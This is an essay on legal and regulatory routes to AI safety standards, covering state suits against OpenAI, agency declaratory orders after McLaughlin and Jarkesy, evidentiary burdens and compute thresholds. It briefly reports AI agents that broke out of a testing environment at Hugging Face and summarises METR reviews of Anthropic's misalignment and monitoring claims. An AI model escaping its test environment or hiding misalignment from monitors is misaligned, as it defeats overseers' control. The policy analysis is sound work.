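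Either company would find it awkward to call these fears absurd. But Amodei was estimating how AI as a whole will turn out over an unspecified period. A judge considering an injunction needs to know how much danger comes from the models the order would stop, and whether stopping them would reduce it. Christiano's statement is closer to what a court needs because it concerns one company and the near future, though he put no number on the risk.

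Uthmeier argues that he can avoid this problem because the state, when it enforces Florida's consumer protection statute, must show only that it will probably win and does not have to prove irreparable harm separately. If he is right, the judge could grant an injunction without deciding whether a catastrophe is likely.

The shortcut works best for Uthmeier's narrower requests. If OpenAI probably misled Floridians by calling ChatGPT safe, the court can order it to stop making that claim. But no one has been deceived by a model that OpenAI has not yet built, so to restrict its development, Uthmeier would have to show that building it is itself unfair to consumers or a nuisance. The incidents in his motion support that only indirectly. OpenAI could add that his original complaint did not include a request for outside approval of new models.

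New Mexico's case against Meta better illustrates what nuisance law can do. After a jury found 75,000 violations and imposed a $375 million penalty, the state also won a $567 million order to abate a public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. A court can therefore impose a very expensive remedy once a state has proved widespread harm, but the AI plaintiffs want some of their most restrictive orders before any trial.

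### Is AI safety a political question?

In an earlier suit, Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar who lives in Hawaii, asked a federal court in 2025 to stop OpenAI from deploying its products in the state until the company adopted certain safety measures. He accused OpenAI of defective and negligent design, failure to warn and public nuisance.

Hunt tried to avoid making the court invent a standard. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he explains that he wanted OpenAI to adopt measures it had publicly endorsed, including an earlier commitment to spend 20 percent of its computing resources on safety research. This was sensible because a judge can compare a company's conduct with its own words more easily than with an ideal safety program. But he also wanted changes to OpenAI's governance and protections for Hawaii's culture, and the court would have had to invent much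 of the standard for those.

OpenAI replied that the court should dismiss the case because AI regulation is a **political question** for Congress and the President. Under the political question doctrine, federal judges decline to decide matters that the Constitution gives to another branch or that they have no legal standard for deciding. Hunt answered that neither Congress nor the President had done anything to regulate AI, and that his efforts to get bills through Hawaii's legislature had failed.

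Hunt's frustration is understandable, but a legislature's failure to act does not by itself give a court the power to act. His claims offered a better answer, because courts regularly decide whether a product was defective or a warning inadequate, and those questions do not become political because the product is important or controversial. OpenAI's argument was stronger against the remedy, since no principle of product liability explains why a company should spend 20 percent of its computing power on safety rather than 10 or 40. Hunt does not appear to have won the pause he wanted.

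The new suits are better protected against this argument. They are mostly in state courts, which do not have to follow the federal doctrine, although state judges also worry about taking over the work of legislators. An attorney general who enforces a consumer protection statute is also using a power the state's legislature granted, which is a good reason to hear the case. But the legislature may not have expected anyone to use the statute to license AI research.

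### An order that stops at the state line

Even a successful state suit might not control how a company develops its models. The Florida provision that Uthmeier cites makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", but OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and Tom's Hardware doubts that his proposed order would have any force outside Florida.

His requests about minors avoid this difficulty because they concern people in Florida. The court could perhaps bar OpenAI from selling a new model in Florida unless an outsider had approved it, but OpenAI could still train and use the model in another state. Such an order would do little to prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face, where the agents escaped during testing.

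Several of the defendants in the nonprofits' suit have their headquarters in California, so a judge in San Francisco could more plausibly issue orders about their research. The same is true of the California attorney general's suit against OpenAI.

### "Not just one company"

The case for judicial action is strongest if the nonprofit plaintiffs are right that little else would prevent a disaster. They argue that no other industry is allowed to treat the development of unsafe products as inevitable, or to regulate itself when its products could kill everyone. Some AI executives have supported slowing down, but a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. A court order could reduce that risk if it covered enough competitors, and it could come sooner than a statute.

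OpenAI gave much the same reply to Florida and the eight other states. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said governments should help set "robust safety standards" and that the company wanted policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company".

This is a good policy objection. If Florida stopped OpenAI alone, customers and researchers could move to its rivals, and the total risk might hardly change. The objection is much weaker as a legal defense, because a company that has deceived consumers or endangered the public usually cannot escape an order by showing that its competitors do the same. It is also convenient for OpenAI, because the industry-wide rules the company prefers do not yet exist at the federal level.

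The nonprofits have partly answered the objection by suing five developers at once. But an injunction generally binds only the parties and those acting with them, so a foreign developer or a laboratory founded next year could still build whatever the order barred the five from building. If a judge tried to extend the order to those outsiders, they could object that they had no chance to be heard in the case.

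A narrower judgment could still influence companies outside the case. Suppose a judge heard engineers from both sides and found it unreasonable to test hundreds of agents with their hacking filters off in an environment that nobody had checked. The order would bind only one developer, but other companies would know that plaintiffs would cite the ruling against them if they kept testing that way and their agents escaped.

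## What a general ruling would do to AI developers

An agency's declaratory ruling, like a judgment against one company, can influence companies outside the case. How much it binds or protects a company depends largely on that company's role in the proceeding.

Suppose Congress requires developers to take "reasonable precautions" before releasing a frontier model, and puts an agency in charge. This avoids the doubts about authority that the biosecurity researchers' petition to the FTC would face. Companies can challenge the new agency's orders the same way they challenge the FCC's.

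Suppose a large developer petitions an agency for a declaratory order. The developer keeps its model's weights on its own servers, where it can monitor customers and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It plans to give an outside evaluator 30 days of access before release. The agency takes comments and declares the plan reasonable. It adds that any developer that releases a model without a comparable outside test breaks the law if the model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon.

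A rival developer had filed comments opposing the test. A small developer that publishes its models' weights for anyone to download never heard of the proceeding.

### The petitioner

The Administrative Conference of the United States explains that the order binds the agency and the petitioner, but only on the facts the agency assumed. The agency could not later penalize the petitioner for releasing the model it had described. But if the petitioner removed a safeguard or cut the test to 20 days, it would lose this protection. Developers update their models often, so an order about one version may soon describe a version they no longer sell.

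The agency may also change its position if it gives adequate reasons, and it would have good reasons as models improve. The petitioner could still defend a release it made under the old order, but could not count on the same answer for its next model.

A petitioner that dislikes the order has to challenge it quickly. The Hobbs Act, a 1950 statute that covers many orders of the FCC, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and several other agencies, gives a "party aggrieved" 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review an order.

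### San Antonio's late petition

The order does not name the rival, so according to the Administrative Conference, the ruling is only guidance for it. The rival still has a reason to challenge the ruling in court, because the agency will cite it in later cases. It has the same 60 days to do so as the petitioner, and submitting comments does not extend that deadline.

San Antonio missed this deadline in the litigation over the FCC's time limits for wireless antennas. The FCC issued its ruling on November 18, 2009, and the city of Arlington asked the Fifth Circuit to review it 57 days later. Several organizations had asked the FCC to reconsider, and San Antonio filed comments supporting them and waited for the answer. After the FCC refused, San Antonio filed its own petition for review on October 1, 2010.

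The court dismissed San Antonio's petition as too late. Owen explained that a request for reconsideration suspends the deadline for seeking court review only for the party that files it, and San Antonio had merely supported someone else's request. The city could not challenge the FCC's refusal to reconsider either, because the refusal decided nothing new. San Antonio had also joined Arlington's case as an intervenor, but the judges let it argue only about issues that Arlington had raised, because otherwise intervenors could add new issues as late as 90 days after a ruling.

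San Antonio therefore lost two arguments without a decision on either. It had objected to the part of the ruling that barred towns from rejecting a wireless company solely because another already served the area. It had also accused the FCC of violating the Regulatory Flexibility Act, which requires agencies to consider how their rules affect small businesses and small local governments. A small AI developer might well want to make the same complaint.

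San Antonio missed its deadline even though it had lawyers and had followed the proceeding closely. A developer that has never heard of a ruling is even more likely to miss the deadline.

### Twelve faxes

Until 2025, a party that missed the deadline for challenging an agency order covered by the Hobbs Act could have little chance to contest it later. Several federal appeals courts had held that trial judges could not question such an order, even in a later lawsuit between private parties.

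In 2019 the Supreme Court considered whether trial judges had to follow an FCC order that interpreted "unsolicited advertisement" in a law on junk faxes, but it did not decide. Justia's *PDR Network, LLC v. Carlton Harris Chiropractic, Inc* (2019) summarizes the two questions the Court sent back to the lower court. If the order only interpreted the statute, a trial judge may not have to follow it. If PDR Network lacked a "prior" and "adequate" chance to challenge the order, the company may be able to do so in the lawsuit. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Leveling—or Blowing Up—the Hobbs Act Playing Field?* (2025), the justices stressed the word "may" because they were not resolving either issue.

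The Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp.* (2025) by six votes to three. McLaughlin, a chiropractic practice, sued the healthcare company McKesson in 2014 over fax advertisements from 2009 and 2010. It sued for itself and on behalf of other recipients, some of whom had received the faxes by email or through a website. The law provides at least $500 in damages for each unlawful fax.

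While the case was pending, an unrelated company asked the FCC whether the law covered online fax services, and in 2019 the FCC declared that it did not. The trial judge considered this declaration binding, ruled against McLaughlin on the online faxes and ended the class action, which left McLaughlin with $6,000 for twelve faxes.

The Supreme Court held that the judge should have interpreted the law independently, while giving the FCC's view "appropriate respect". Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that people can normally dispute an agency's reading of a statute when someone sues to enforce it, unless Congress has clearly ruled this out. He thought it would be grossly unfair to expect everyone an order might someday affect to sue within 60 days, because some would not know about the order and some companies would not exist yet.

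A year earlier, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court had ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges deferred to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. National Review (2025) says *McLaughlin* reached the same conclusion in a different setting. An agency therefore cannot get more deference merely because the deadline for challenging its order has passed.

Both the rival and the small developer would benefit. If the agency sued either for skipping the outside test, that developer could argue that "reasonable precautions" do not include one, and the judge would have to consider the argument from scratch.

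The rival is less secure because it took part in the proceeding. The Court noted that a company that challenges an order in an appeals court and loses may be unable to reopen the question later. It also left in place a 1970 decision against a party that had lost to an opponent before an agency and then tried to relitigate the issue in a trial court. Filing comments alone probably doesn't make the rival a losing party, but the agency could argue that it does. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to stay out of the proceeding, which would deprive the agency of useful evidence.

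Congress could write an AI statute that bars developers from challenging an agency action in later enforcement cases. The Clean Air Act expressly does this for certain agency actions, which companies generally must challenge within 60 days. The majority warned, however, that such a bar might violate due process if it applied to companies that did not exist, or had no good reason to sue, when the agency acted.

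### Protection that a court can take away

The same decision makes a favorable ruling less dependable. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the FCC was right about online faxes. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit's *True Health Chiropractic, Inc. v. McKesson Corp* (2025) sent the case back to the trial court, so the parties still had no final answer eleven years after McLaughlin sued.

McKesson had not relied on the FCC's declaration, since it sent its faxes about ten years earlier, but other companies may have. Justice Kagan warned in dissent that businesses that had used the FCC's safe harbor for certain faxes could suddenly face liability. Healthcare companies that send text messages face a similar problem. The FCC required different kinds of consent for informational and marketing texts, but individual courts will now decide what the law requires, according to Razmazma and Ratican's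 *Supreme Court's McLaughlin Decision Creates New Uncertainty for Healthcare Text Message Compliance*.

Suppose the rival gives in and adopts the 30-day test. Someone then misuses its model, and a victim sues under the same statute. The judge might decide that reasonable precautions required a longer test or better safeguards. Showing that it had followed the agency's advice might save the rival from extra damages for a willful violation, if the statute provided for them as the fax law does, but it would not be a complete defense.

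The petitioner has a somewhat better argument, because the agency approved its particular plan. The majority in *McLaughlin* distinguished two cases from the 1920s in which an agency had specifically authorized what the defendant was doing. Plaintiffs who wanted to stop that conduct had to challenge the authorization directly instead of suing the defendant in an ordinary court. The petitioner could compare its order to that kind of authorization. But Kagan pointed out that one of the two cases concerned a general rule, so the distinction may not last, and it might not help the petitioner against a claim for damages.

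The petitioner could rely on the order with more confidence if only the agency could enforce the statute, because the order binds the agency. Illinois similarly lets only its attorney general seek penalties under its AI safety act. If any injured person could sue, even the petitioner would have to plan for a judge who disagreed with the agency.

The agency might not be there to defend its ruling in such a suit. The Hobbs Act requires a company that challenges an order directly to notify the government, but Kagan noted that a judge can now reject an order in a private suit that the government does not know about. A judge could therefore reject an AI standard without ever hearing from the engineers who worked on it.

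### "Ship first, litigate later"

Kagan also worried that the majority's approach would be unsafe because it would let companies "ship first, litigate later". In her example, a company that disagreed with a Nuclear Regulatory Commission ban on flying plutonium could put plutonium on a plane and dispute the ban only if the government sued.

Kavanaugh answered that most companies would rather challenge an order early than risk ruinous liability. Kagan agreed that many or most would, but thought Congress could reasonably consider even a few violators too many.

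Her argument is strong for frontier AI. The petitioner could withdraw its model if a court later upheld the testing requirement, but an open-weight developer could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded. Liability is also a weaker deterrent for a small company, which may go bankrupt long before it has paid for the damage from a disaster. A general declaration would not guarantee prompt compliance, so an agency that wanted it would need the power to seek an emergency order against a particular release.

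### The developer that never heard of the ruling

The order does not bind the small developer, so the agency would have to bring a new case under the statute. The order would serve as precedent in that case, so the agency would start from its earlier conclusion, and the developer would have to explain why its situation was different or why the conclusion was wrong.

The small open-weight developer could point to many differences between its case and the petitioner's. The agency approved a 30-day test for a model on the petitioner's own servers, where the company could watch for misuse and repair weaknesses after release. An open-weight developer can do neither once people run the model on their own computers. This difference could persuade the agency that the small developer needs a longer test, so showing that the facts are different will not always help.

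A court's decision about the ruling could restrict the small developer more than the ruling itself. Suppose the rival had challenged the ruling on time and lost. If the agency then sued the small developer in the same federal circuit, the trial judge might have to follow the appeals court's decision, even though the developer took no part in that case. A judge in another circuit could disagree. The developer's chances might therefore depend on how well its rival had argued a case that the developer knew nothing about.

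The developer could also petition the agency for a new ruling. The federal government suggested this route in *McLaughlin* as a substitute for challenging an order in a later lawsuit, but the majority called it "a largely empty promise". An agency may take years to answer, and courts give it considerable leeway if it refuses.

The dissenters would also have helped some small companies. Kagan would have let a new business challenge an old order in a later lawsuit, because the business had no adequate opportunity to do so earlier. She would not have allowed this for a company that negligently missed its chance, so an existing developer that failed to follow the agency's announcements might have lost.

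### Models already released

A general ruling could apply to model weights that a small developer published six months earlier, just as the FCC's ruling on prepaid calling cards applied to past calls.

The developer could answer that it had no warning. Owen quotes a 2007 Ninth Circuit decision, under which an agency may abuse its discretion by announcing a new rule in an adjudication if the rule "operates retroactively and disturbs settled expectations." This defense would be strongest if the agency had told developers they did not need outside tests. If the law had been unclear, the developer would find it harder to show that its expectations were settled.

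An agency that wanted to be lenient might not be able to apply the standard only to later releases. The D.C. Circuit did not let the FCC apply its ruling on one type of calling card only going forward. An agency could more easily justify sparing earlier releases if it admitted that it was changing the law, but then its order would look more like a rule.

A court that rejects an agency's reading of a statute can also make developers liable for past conduct. If the agency had declared outside tests unnecessary and a court later held that the statute had always required them, developers that had relied on the agency could be liable for models they had already released.

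### Fines after *Jarkesy*

A declaratory order carries no penalty, so a developer that ignored the standard would face a fine only after a further proceeding. The Supreme Court has recently limited how agencies may conduct such proceedings.

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud through its in-house process. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the justices relied mainly on the penalties' purpose, which was to punish, and also on securities fraud's similarity to older fraud claims that juries had always heard.

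AT&T and Verizon tried to extend this decision to the FCC, which had assessed penalties of about $57 million and $47 million against them for failing to protect customers' location data. They paid and then sought review. On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against them eight to one in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.*, because they had never been legally obliged to pay. The FCC cannot collect such a penalty itself. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has five years to sue and must then prove the whole case to a jury. The FCC's findings of fact carry no weight at that trial, and the company can also dispute its legal conclusions.

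The companies were understandably surprised. Justice Thomas pointed out in dissent that the FCC had ordered them to pay within 30 days, and that no carrier had ever received a jury trial in a suit to collect such a fine. He accepted the majority's view of the law for future cases but thought these companies deserved a chance to proceed under it.

If Congress copied the FCC's system for AI, a developer could refuse to pay a fine and wait to see whether the government sued. A jury might then have to decide whether a model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies may now refuse to pay more often, though a trial is expensive and even an unpaid fine can hurt a company's reputation. A large developer could afford the trial more easily than a small one.

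Congress might instead let the agency impose binding fines itself, as the Securities and Exchange Commission had done. That would be risky under *Jarkesy*, especially if the violation resembled ordinary negligence, which juries have long decided. An order to delay a release would probably raise fewer problems, because courts have traditionally issued injunctions without juries. The jury right is therefore more likely to slow punishment than to keep an agency from stopping a dangerous release.

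### Who would gain from certainty?

Uncertainty about what regulation requires can discourage investment, as The Regulatory Review notes. A small developer might benefit most from a clear answer, because it cannot afford a large legal team to guess what "reasonable precautions" means. It could read the order issued to the petitioner for free and copy the approved plan, though it would not have the petitioner's legal protection.

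But copying the plan could be expensive. If an outside evaluation costs about the same for any model, it will take a larger share of a small company's budget. A 30-day delay might also matter more to a company with one product than to one with twenty. State legislatures can soften these effects by exempting smaller companies, as Illinois did when it reserved its heaviest duties for developers with large revenues. An agency that claimed only to interpret the words "reasonable precautions" would struggle to derive a revenue threshold from them.

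The petitioner would have an advantage even if it did not intend to harm competitors. It would choose the facts in the petition and describe a safety process it already used, and the agency might then treat that process as the standard for everyone else. A rival with a different but equally safe method would have to persuade the agency that its method was comparable.

The decisions about faxes, antennas and calling cards cannot show how large these effects would be. The agency would need to know what evaluations cost, how long developers wait for a qualified evaluator, and whether small companies delay or abandon releases as a result. It would also have to weigh these effects against the harm that testing prevents, including harm to people who had never used the model.

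It could get some of this information by inviting open-weight developers to comment before ruling. If none replied, it could limit the order to models that developers keep on their own servers, and wait to decide what open-weight developers must do until one of them brings it a model and a testing plan.

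## Whether such standards would run ahead of the evidence

An agency that invited every developer to comment would learn what an outside test costs, but it would still have to decide how strong the evidence of danger must be before requiring such a test.

The International AI Safety Report, a multinational review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the **evidence dilemma**. Governments that act on limited evidence may lock in ineffective rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to a serious danger. An early mistake could be especially harmful in a declaratory order, because the order may apply to models that developers have already released.

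### The option to write a better rule later

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organization, argued in comments to the White House's science office that regulators should wait. Its main argument is option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. A regulator that waits can see how people use AI and what goes wrong, then write a rule that fits, whereas one that acts now will probably ban some useful things and miss some harmful ones. In the meantime, ICLE would rely on existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products.

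ICLE also argues that bad rules last. It quotes Gus Hurwitz and Geoffrey Manne, who point out that if Amazon Prime had been a poor idea, customers would have gone elsewhere and it would have failed, whereas a regulation keeps the force of law whether it is good or bad.

ICLE's model is the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004. ICLE says Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from regulating the safety of commercial human spaceflight until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. Companies had to warn passengers of the risks in writing, disclose their vehicles' safety records and obtain informed consent. ICLE credits this policy with helping a new industry grow and giving the FAA enough flight data to base its standards on evidence.

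The example is good, but it supports less than ICLE wants. The FAA kept its power to license launches and enforce safety standards protecting the general public. Congress postponed only the rules that would have protected passengers, who had read the warnings and chosen to fly. Most victims of an AI-assisted epidemic would not have agreed to the risk, so they resemble the people living under the flight path, whom the FAA protected from the start.

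Waiting can also eliminate options, because nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. A regulator can drop a 30-day testing requirement next year if it proves useless. ICLE's argument is much stronger against requirements that are hard to undo, such as one that makes developers abandon a whole line of research.

### The reviews nobody had found

The Federal Trade Commission has already set aside one AI order for lack of evidence. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, an AI writing service with a tool for drafting customer reviews, of giving businesses the means to deceive people, since they could post the drafts as genuine. The commissioners voted three to two to approve the consent order, which settled the case on agreed terms.

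On December 22, 2025, the FTC's two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, voted to set aside the order against Rytr. The law firm Mintz reports that they found almost no "empirical or even qualitative evidence" that the tool had injured consumers or was likely to. The original complaint did not allege that any customer had posted a draft, or that Rytr knew of anyone misusing the tool. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had warned that the theory behind the case could also apply to makers of pencils, printers and billboards.

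The commissioners had a point on the facts, since fake reviews appear in public and investigators could have looked for some. But for a model that helps with biological weapons, the equivalent proof would be an attack, or at least a serious attempt, so an agency that insisted on such proof could never prevent the first one.

The decision is also a poor guide to how much evidence the law requires, because the commissioners relied partly on policy. They cited President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed the FTC to review orders that unduly burden AI innovation. A future commission with different instructions might find the same facts sufficient.

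Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes a more useful demand for evidence, which is that people trace the actual route from a technology to a disaster. Its two writers expect this to reveal more familiar risks and less sweeping remedies. They claim no expertise in AI, but they have spent years examining predictions of environmental catastrophe. They accept that the agents that broke into Hugging Face are a reason for concern, but doubt that the agents acted of their own volition. An agency could meet the demand for evidence by explaining which capability worries it, who might misuse that capability and which step a test would block, but not by citing an executive's estimate of the chance of doom.

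### A shutdown without published reasons

In July 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained about standards that nobody outside the government could see. Anthropic had decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models. The White House then used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using them. Anthropic found the ban so hard to enforce that it shut the models down. Fable returned weeks later with new safeguards and more limited capabilities.

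Cato objected to the government's controls on AI models, saying that "no one knows what made them too dangerous to release" or what would make them safe enough. It reports that the government justified the controls with verbal evidence and cited no expert evaluation. Cato dislikes the Food and Drug Administration's drug approval process but thinks the agency at least has to make technical decisions about specific risks. Cato called the testing of AI models a licensing system in disguise and asked Congress to replace it with a clear statute limited to significant risks.

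Cato's argument counts against secret standards more than early ones. The lack of a binding safety standard did not protect Anthropic from regulation based on incomplete evidence. A published declaratory order would avoid several of the faults Cato lists, because developers could read the test in advance, criticize the evidence and ask a court to review the result. Cato would still have good reason to object if the agency lacked authority from Congress.

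### Evidence that developers hold

Stephen Casper and two colleagues argued in 2025 that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI can defeat its own purpose, because regulation is one of the ways to get that evidence. They wanted governments to begin by making it easier to identify and study the risks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) are much more wary of regulation but reach a similar view in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They accept that experts disagree about how to measure the risks and when they will arise, and they think reducing that uncertainty is perhaps the main task of frontier regulation for now. On this view, uncertainty is a reason to require information, though it may also be a reason to put off detailed technical limits.

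The argument is persuasive because a developer knows things about its models that outsiders cannot observe, and sometimes misses important things itself. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. The company had not noticed the gap earlier and raised one of its risk ratings as a result. An outsider waiting for evidence during those months would have seen nothing wrong.

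*The perilous state of frontier AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a more general shortage of information. It cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that the leading laboratories consistently report their models' capabilities but omit results for most safety benchmarks. It also cites the International AI Safety Report's conclusion that the gap between what models can do and what anyone can verify as safe is widening.

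Advocates of early action often compare AI with nuclear power. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* argues that the United States did not wait for a reactor to melt down before it created an independent regulator with the power to inspect. But for decades one agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened only in 1975, nine years after fuel partly melted in a reactor near Detroit. Still, the government licensed and inspected reactors long before it had a record of major accidents to learn from.

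### What outside evaluators can establish

The best test of how much anyone can prove today comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models and takes no payment from their developers. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its own models, part of which covered misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models were unlikely to have strong abilities that they could hide, and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affected their behavior everywhere. It also claims that if a model did misbehave, other safeguards would probably limit the damage. Anthropic lists ways it might be wrong, such as failing to notice how often models recognize that they are being tested.

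Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they believed this mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, rather than the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the report's public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

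Both sides of the argument over when to set standards can use this review. Those who want to wait can point out that independent experts examined a leading developer and found the risk low. But that finding depends on the models' limited capabilities, so it becomes less reliable with each stronger model, and the evaluators doubted that the company's methods would reveal the change.

METR soon had evidence that the change was coming quickly. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on staff interviews and internal data that Anthropic supplied over about eleven weeks, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating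 AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and thought AI's own help with research explained much of the speedup.

METR acknowledged that the estimate has weaknesses. It may hold only for well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and METR's staff disagreed about parts of it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

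On the same day, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about the danger that AI will automate AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A legal duty tied to that threshold might have applied to models that were safe enough on the best available evidence. A duty to stop work would then have been wasteful, but a duty to test more often and tell a regulator would have been a sensible use of an early warning.

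Outsiders could not check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Even the researchers who saw the evidence thought much of it had several plausible interpretations. An agency or court would need the power to examine such material in confidence, and should expect experts to disagree about what the material means.

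A required pass mark would raise further problems. In November 2026 Anthropic wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (an eval is a test of a model). Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, according to the company, results can change depending on whether questions are multiple-choice or how a tester arranges the answers. A model that refuses every question about suicide may score well and still fail a person in crisis. Sometimes there is no usable score. In June METR tried but could not measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks by itself.

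The evidence supports some standards much better than others. METR's work shows that outside reviewers can find gaps in a developer's argument, so an agency could reasonably require such a review. A fixed score as the line between safe and dangerous models would be much harder to defend.

### Fifty-seven months

A standard that fits the evidence when the petition is filed may no longer fit by the time the courts finish reviewing it. In the dispute over time limits for wireless antennas, the FCC gave public notice of the industry's petition in August 2008 and ruled in November 2009. The Fifth Circuit decided the case in January 2012, and the Supreme Court in May 2013, nearly five years after the notice.

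That makes four years and nine months for a question about how long a town may take to approve an antenna. Approving an antenna did not change much in that time. An AI question published in March 2022 would have reached the same stage in December 2026. The comments would have come in before ChatGPT existed, so even well-informed ones would have described a different technology.

The comparison is slightly unfair to agencies. A petition for court review does not by itself suspend an order, so developers might have to treat a standard as the agency's position long before the last appeal is decided. The FCC also took just under three months to go from its inquiry on AI and robocalls to its ruling on cloned voices. But that question was easy, and harder ones can stall before an agency decides anything. ICLE describes how General Motors asked federal regulators in January 2018 to exempt a self-driving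 car from rules written for human drivers. The regulators took 15 months to ask for public comment and had not decided the petition when the company withdrew it in 2020.

An agency could not keep up if it had to issue a new order to decide every technical detail. It might keep up if the order settled a lasting legal question, such as whether "reasonable precautions" include an outside test, and left the choice of test to something easier to revise.

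### When 10^26 is no longer enough

Compute thresholds show how quickly a technical detail can go out of date. Suppose that a model needs 10^26 operations of training today to reach a certain dangerous capability, and that better methods halve this requirement every eight months. After *t* months, a developer needs:

10^26 × (1/2)^(t/8) operations

If the computation needed to train a model with a given capability halves every eight months, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take one eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10^25, in two years. A law that applies only above 10^26 operations would then miss a model with the capability that worried its drafters.

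The eight-month rate is an assumption. It matches a 2024 estimate for language models by researchers at Epoch AI, which put the likely range at roughly five to 14 months and used models released up to 2023. METR's newer estimate from Anthropic is not a halving time, because it measures how fast capabilities improve rather than how much computation a fixed capability needs. But METR ruled out growing compute as the explanation for the faster progress, so the true halving time may well be shorter now. The result depends heavily on it:

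| Assumed halving time | Operations needed after one year | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| 4 months | 1.25 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 |

Over the 57 months of the antenna dispute, an eight-month halving time would reduce the requirement about 140-fold.

The largest developers would probably keep training above 10^26, so the threshold would still cover their newest models. It would miss cheaper models that match what the leaders' models could do two years earlier. Whether that matters depends on how well society has prepared for those capabilities by then.

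Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini as a model that a threshold probably would have missed. Released in 2024, it was a small model trained to reason before it answers. It could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 training operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. Such models also improve when they get more computing power to think about each question, which a count of training operations does not include.

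Even how to count training computation is disputed. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include computation used to generate artificial training data, or used in a training run that failed. They also ask what happens if a model above the compute threshold discovers a better design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. Automated research makes that scenario much more likely.

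*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares several corrections that legislators have tried. An early version of SB 1047 would also have covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That would have included an equally capable model trained with less compute, but after industry objections the drafters replaced the test with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which excludes cheaper models. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can change that number. In the example above, the lower European threshold would keep covering the capability for about 27 months.

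### Standards that can change

An agency that is unsure of its evidence can write a standard that is easier to correct. The simplest method is a **rebuttable presumption**, which applies unless someone proves it should not. The agency might presume that releasing a certain kind of model without 30 days of outside testing is unreasonable, and let a developer show that its own method is as safe. This puts the burden of producing evidence on the developer, who has it.

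The FCC's time limits for antennas worked this way, and some of their details would suit AI. Owen notes that a town and a wireless company could agree to extend the deadline. The clock also stopped while a company supplied missing information, as long as the town pointed out the gap within 30 days. An AI order could pause a testing period until the developer gave evaluators the access they needed. The legal disadvantage is that the Fifth Circuit thought the FCC's presumption looked like a rule, partly because it settled so little immediately.

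A presumption helps one developer at a time but does not make the agency reconsider the standard itself. ICLE wants future AI regulations to have expiry dates and mandatory periodic reviews. If an order lasted two years and its replacement took fifteen months, as the FCC's ruling did, the agency would have to start work on the replacement nine months after issuing the order. A slow agency, or one whose new leaders disliked the standard, could let it lapse without explaining why.

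Whether a standard should expire by default depends on how burdensome it is. An order that keeps a model off the market should expire unless the agency renews it with fresh evidence, because a mistaken order deprives people of something useful every day it is in force. An easily met duty to run tests should stay in force until the agency has reviewed it and given reasons for a change.

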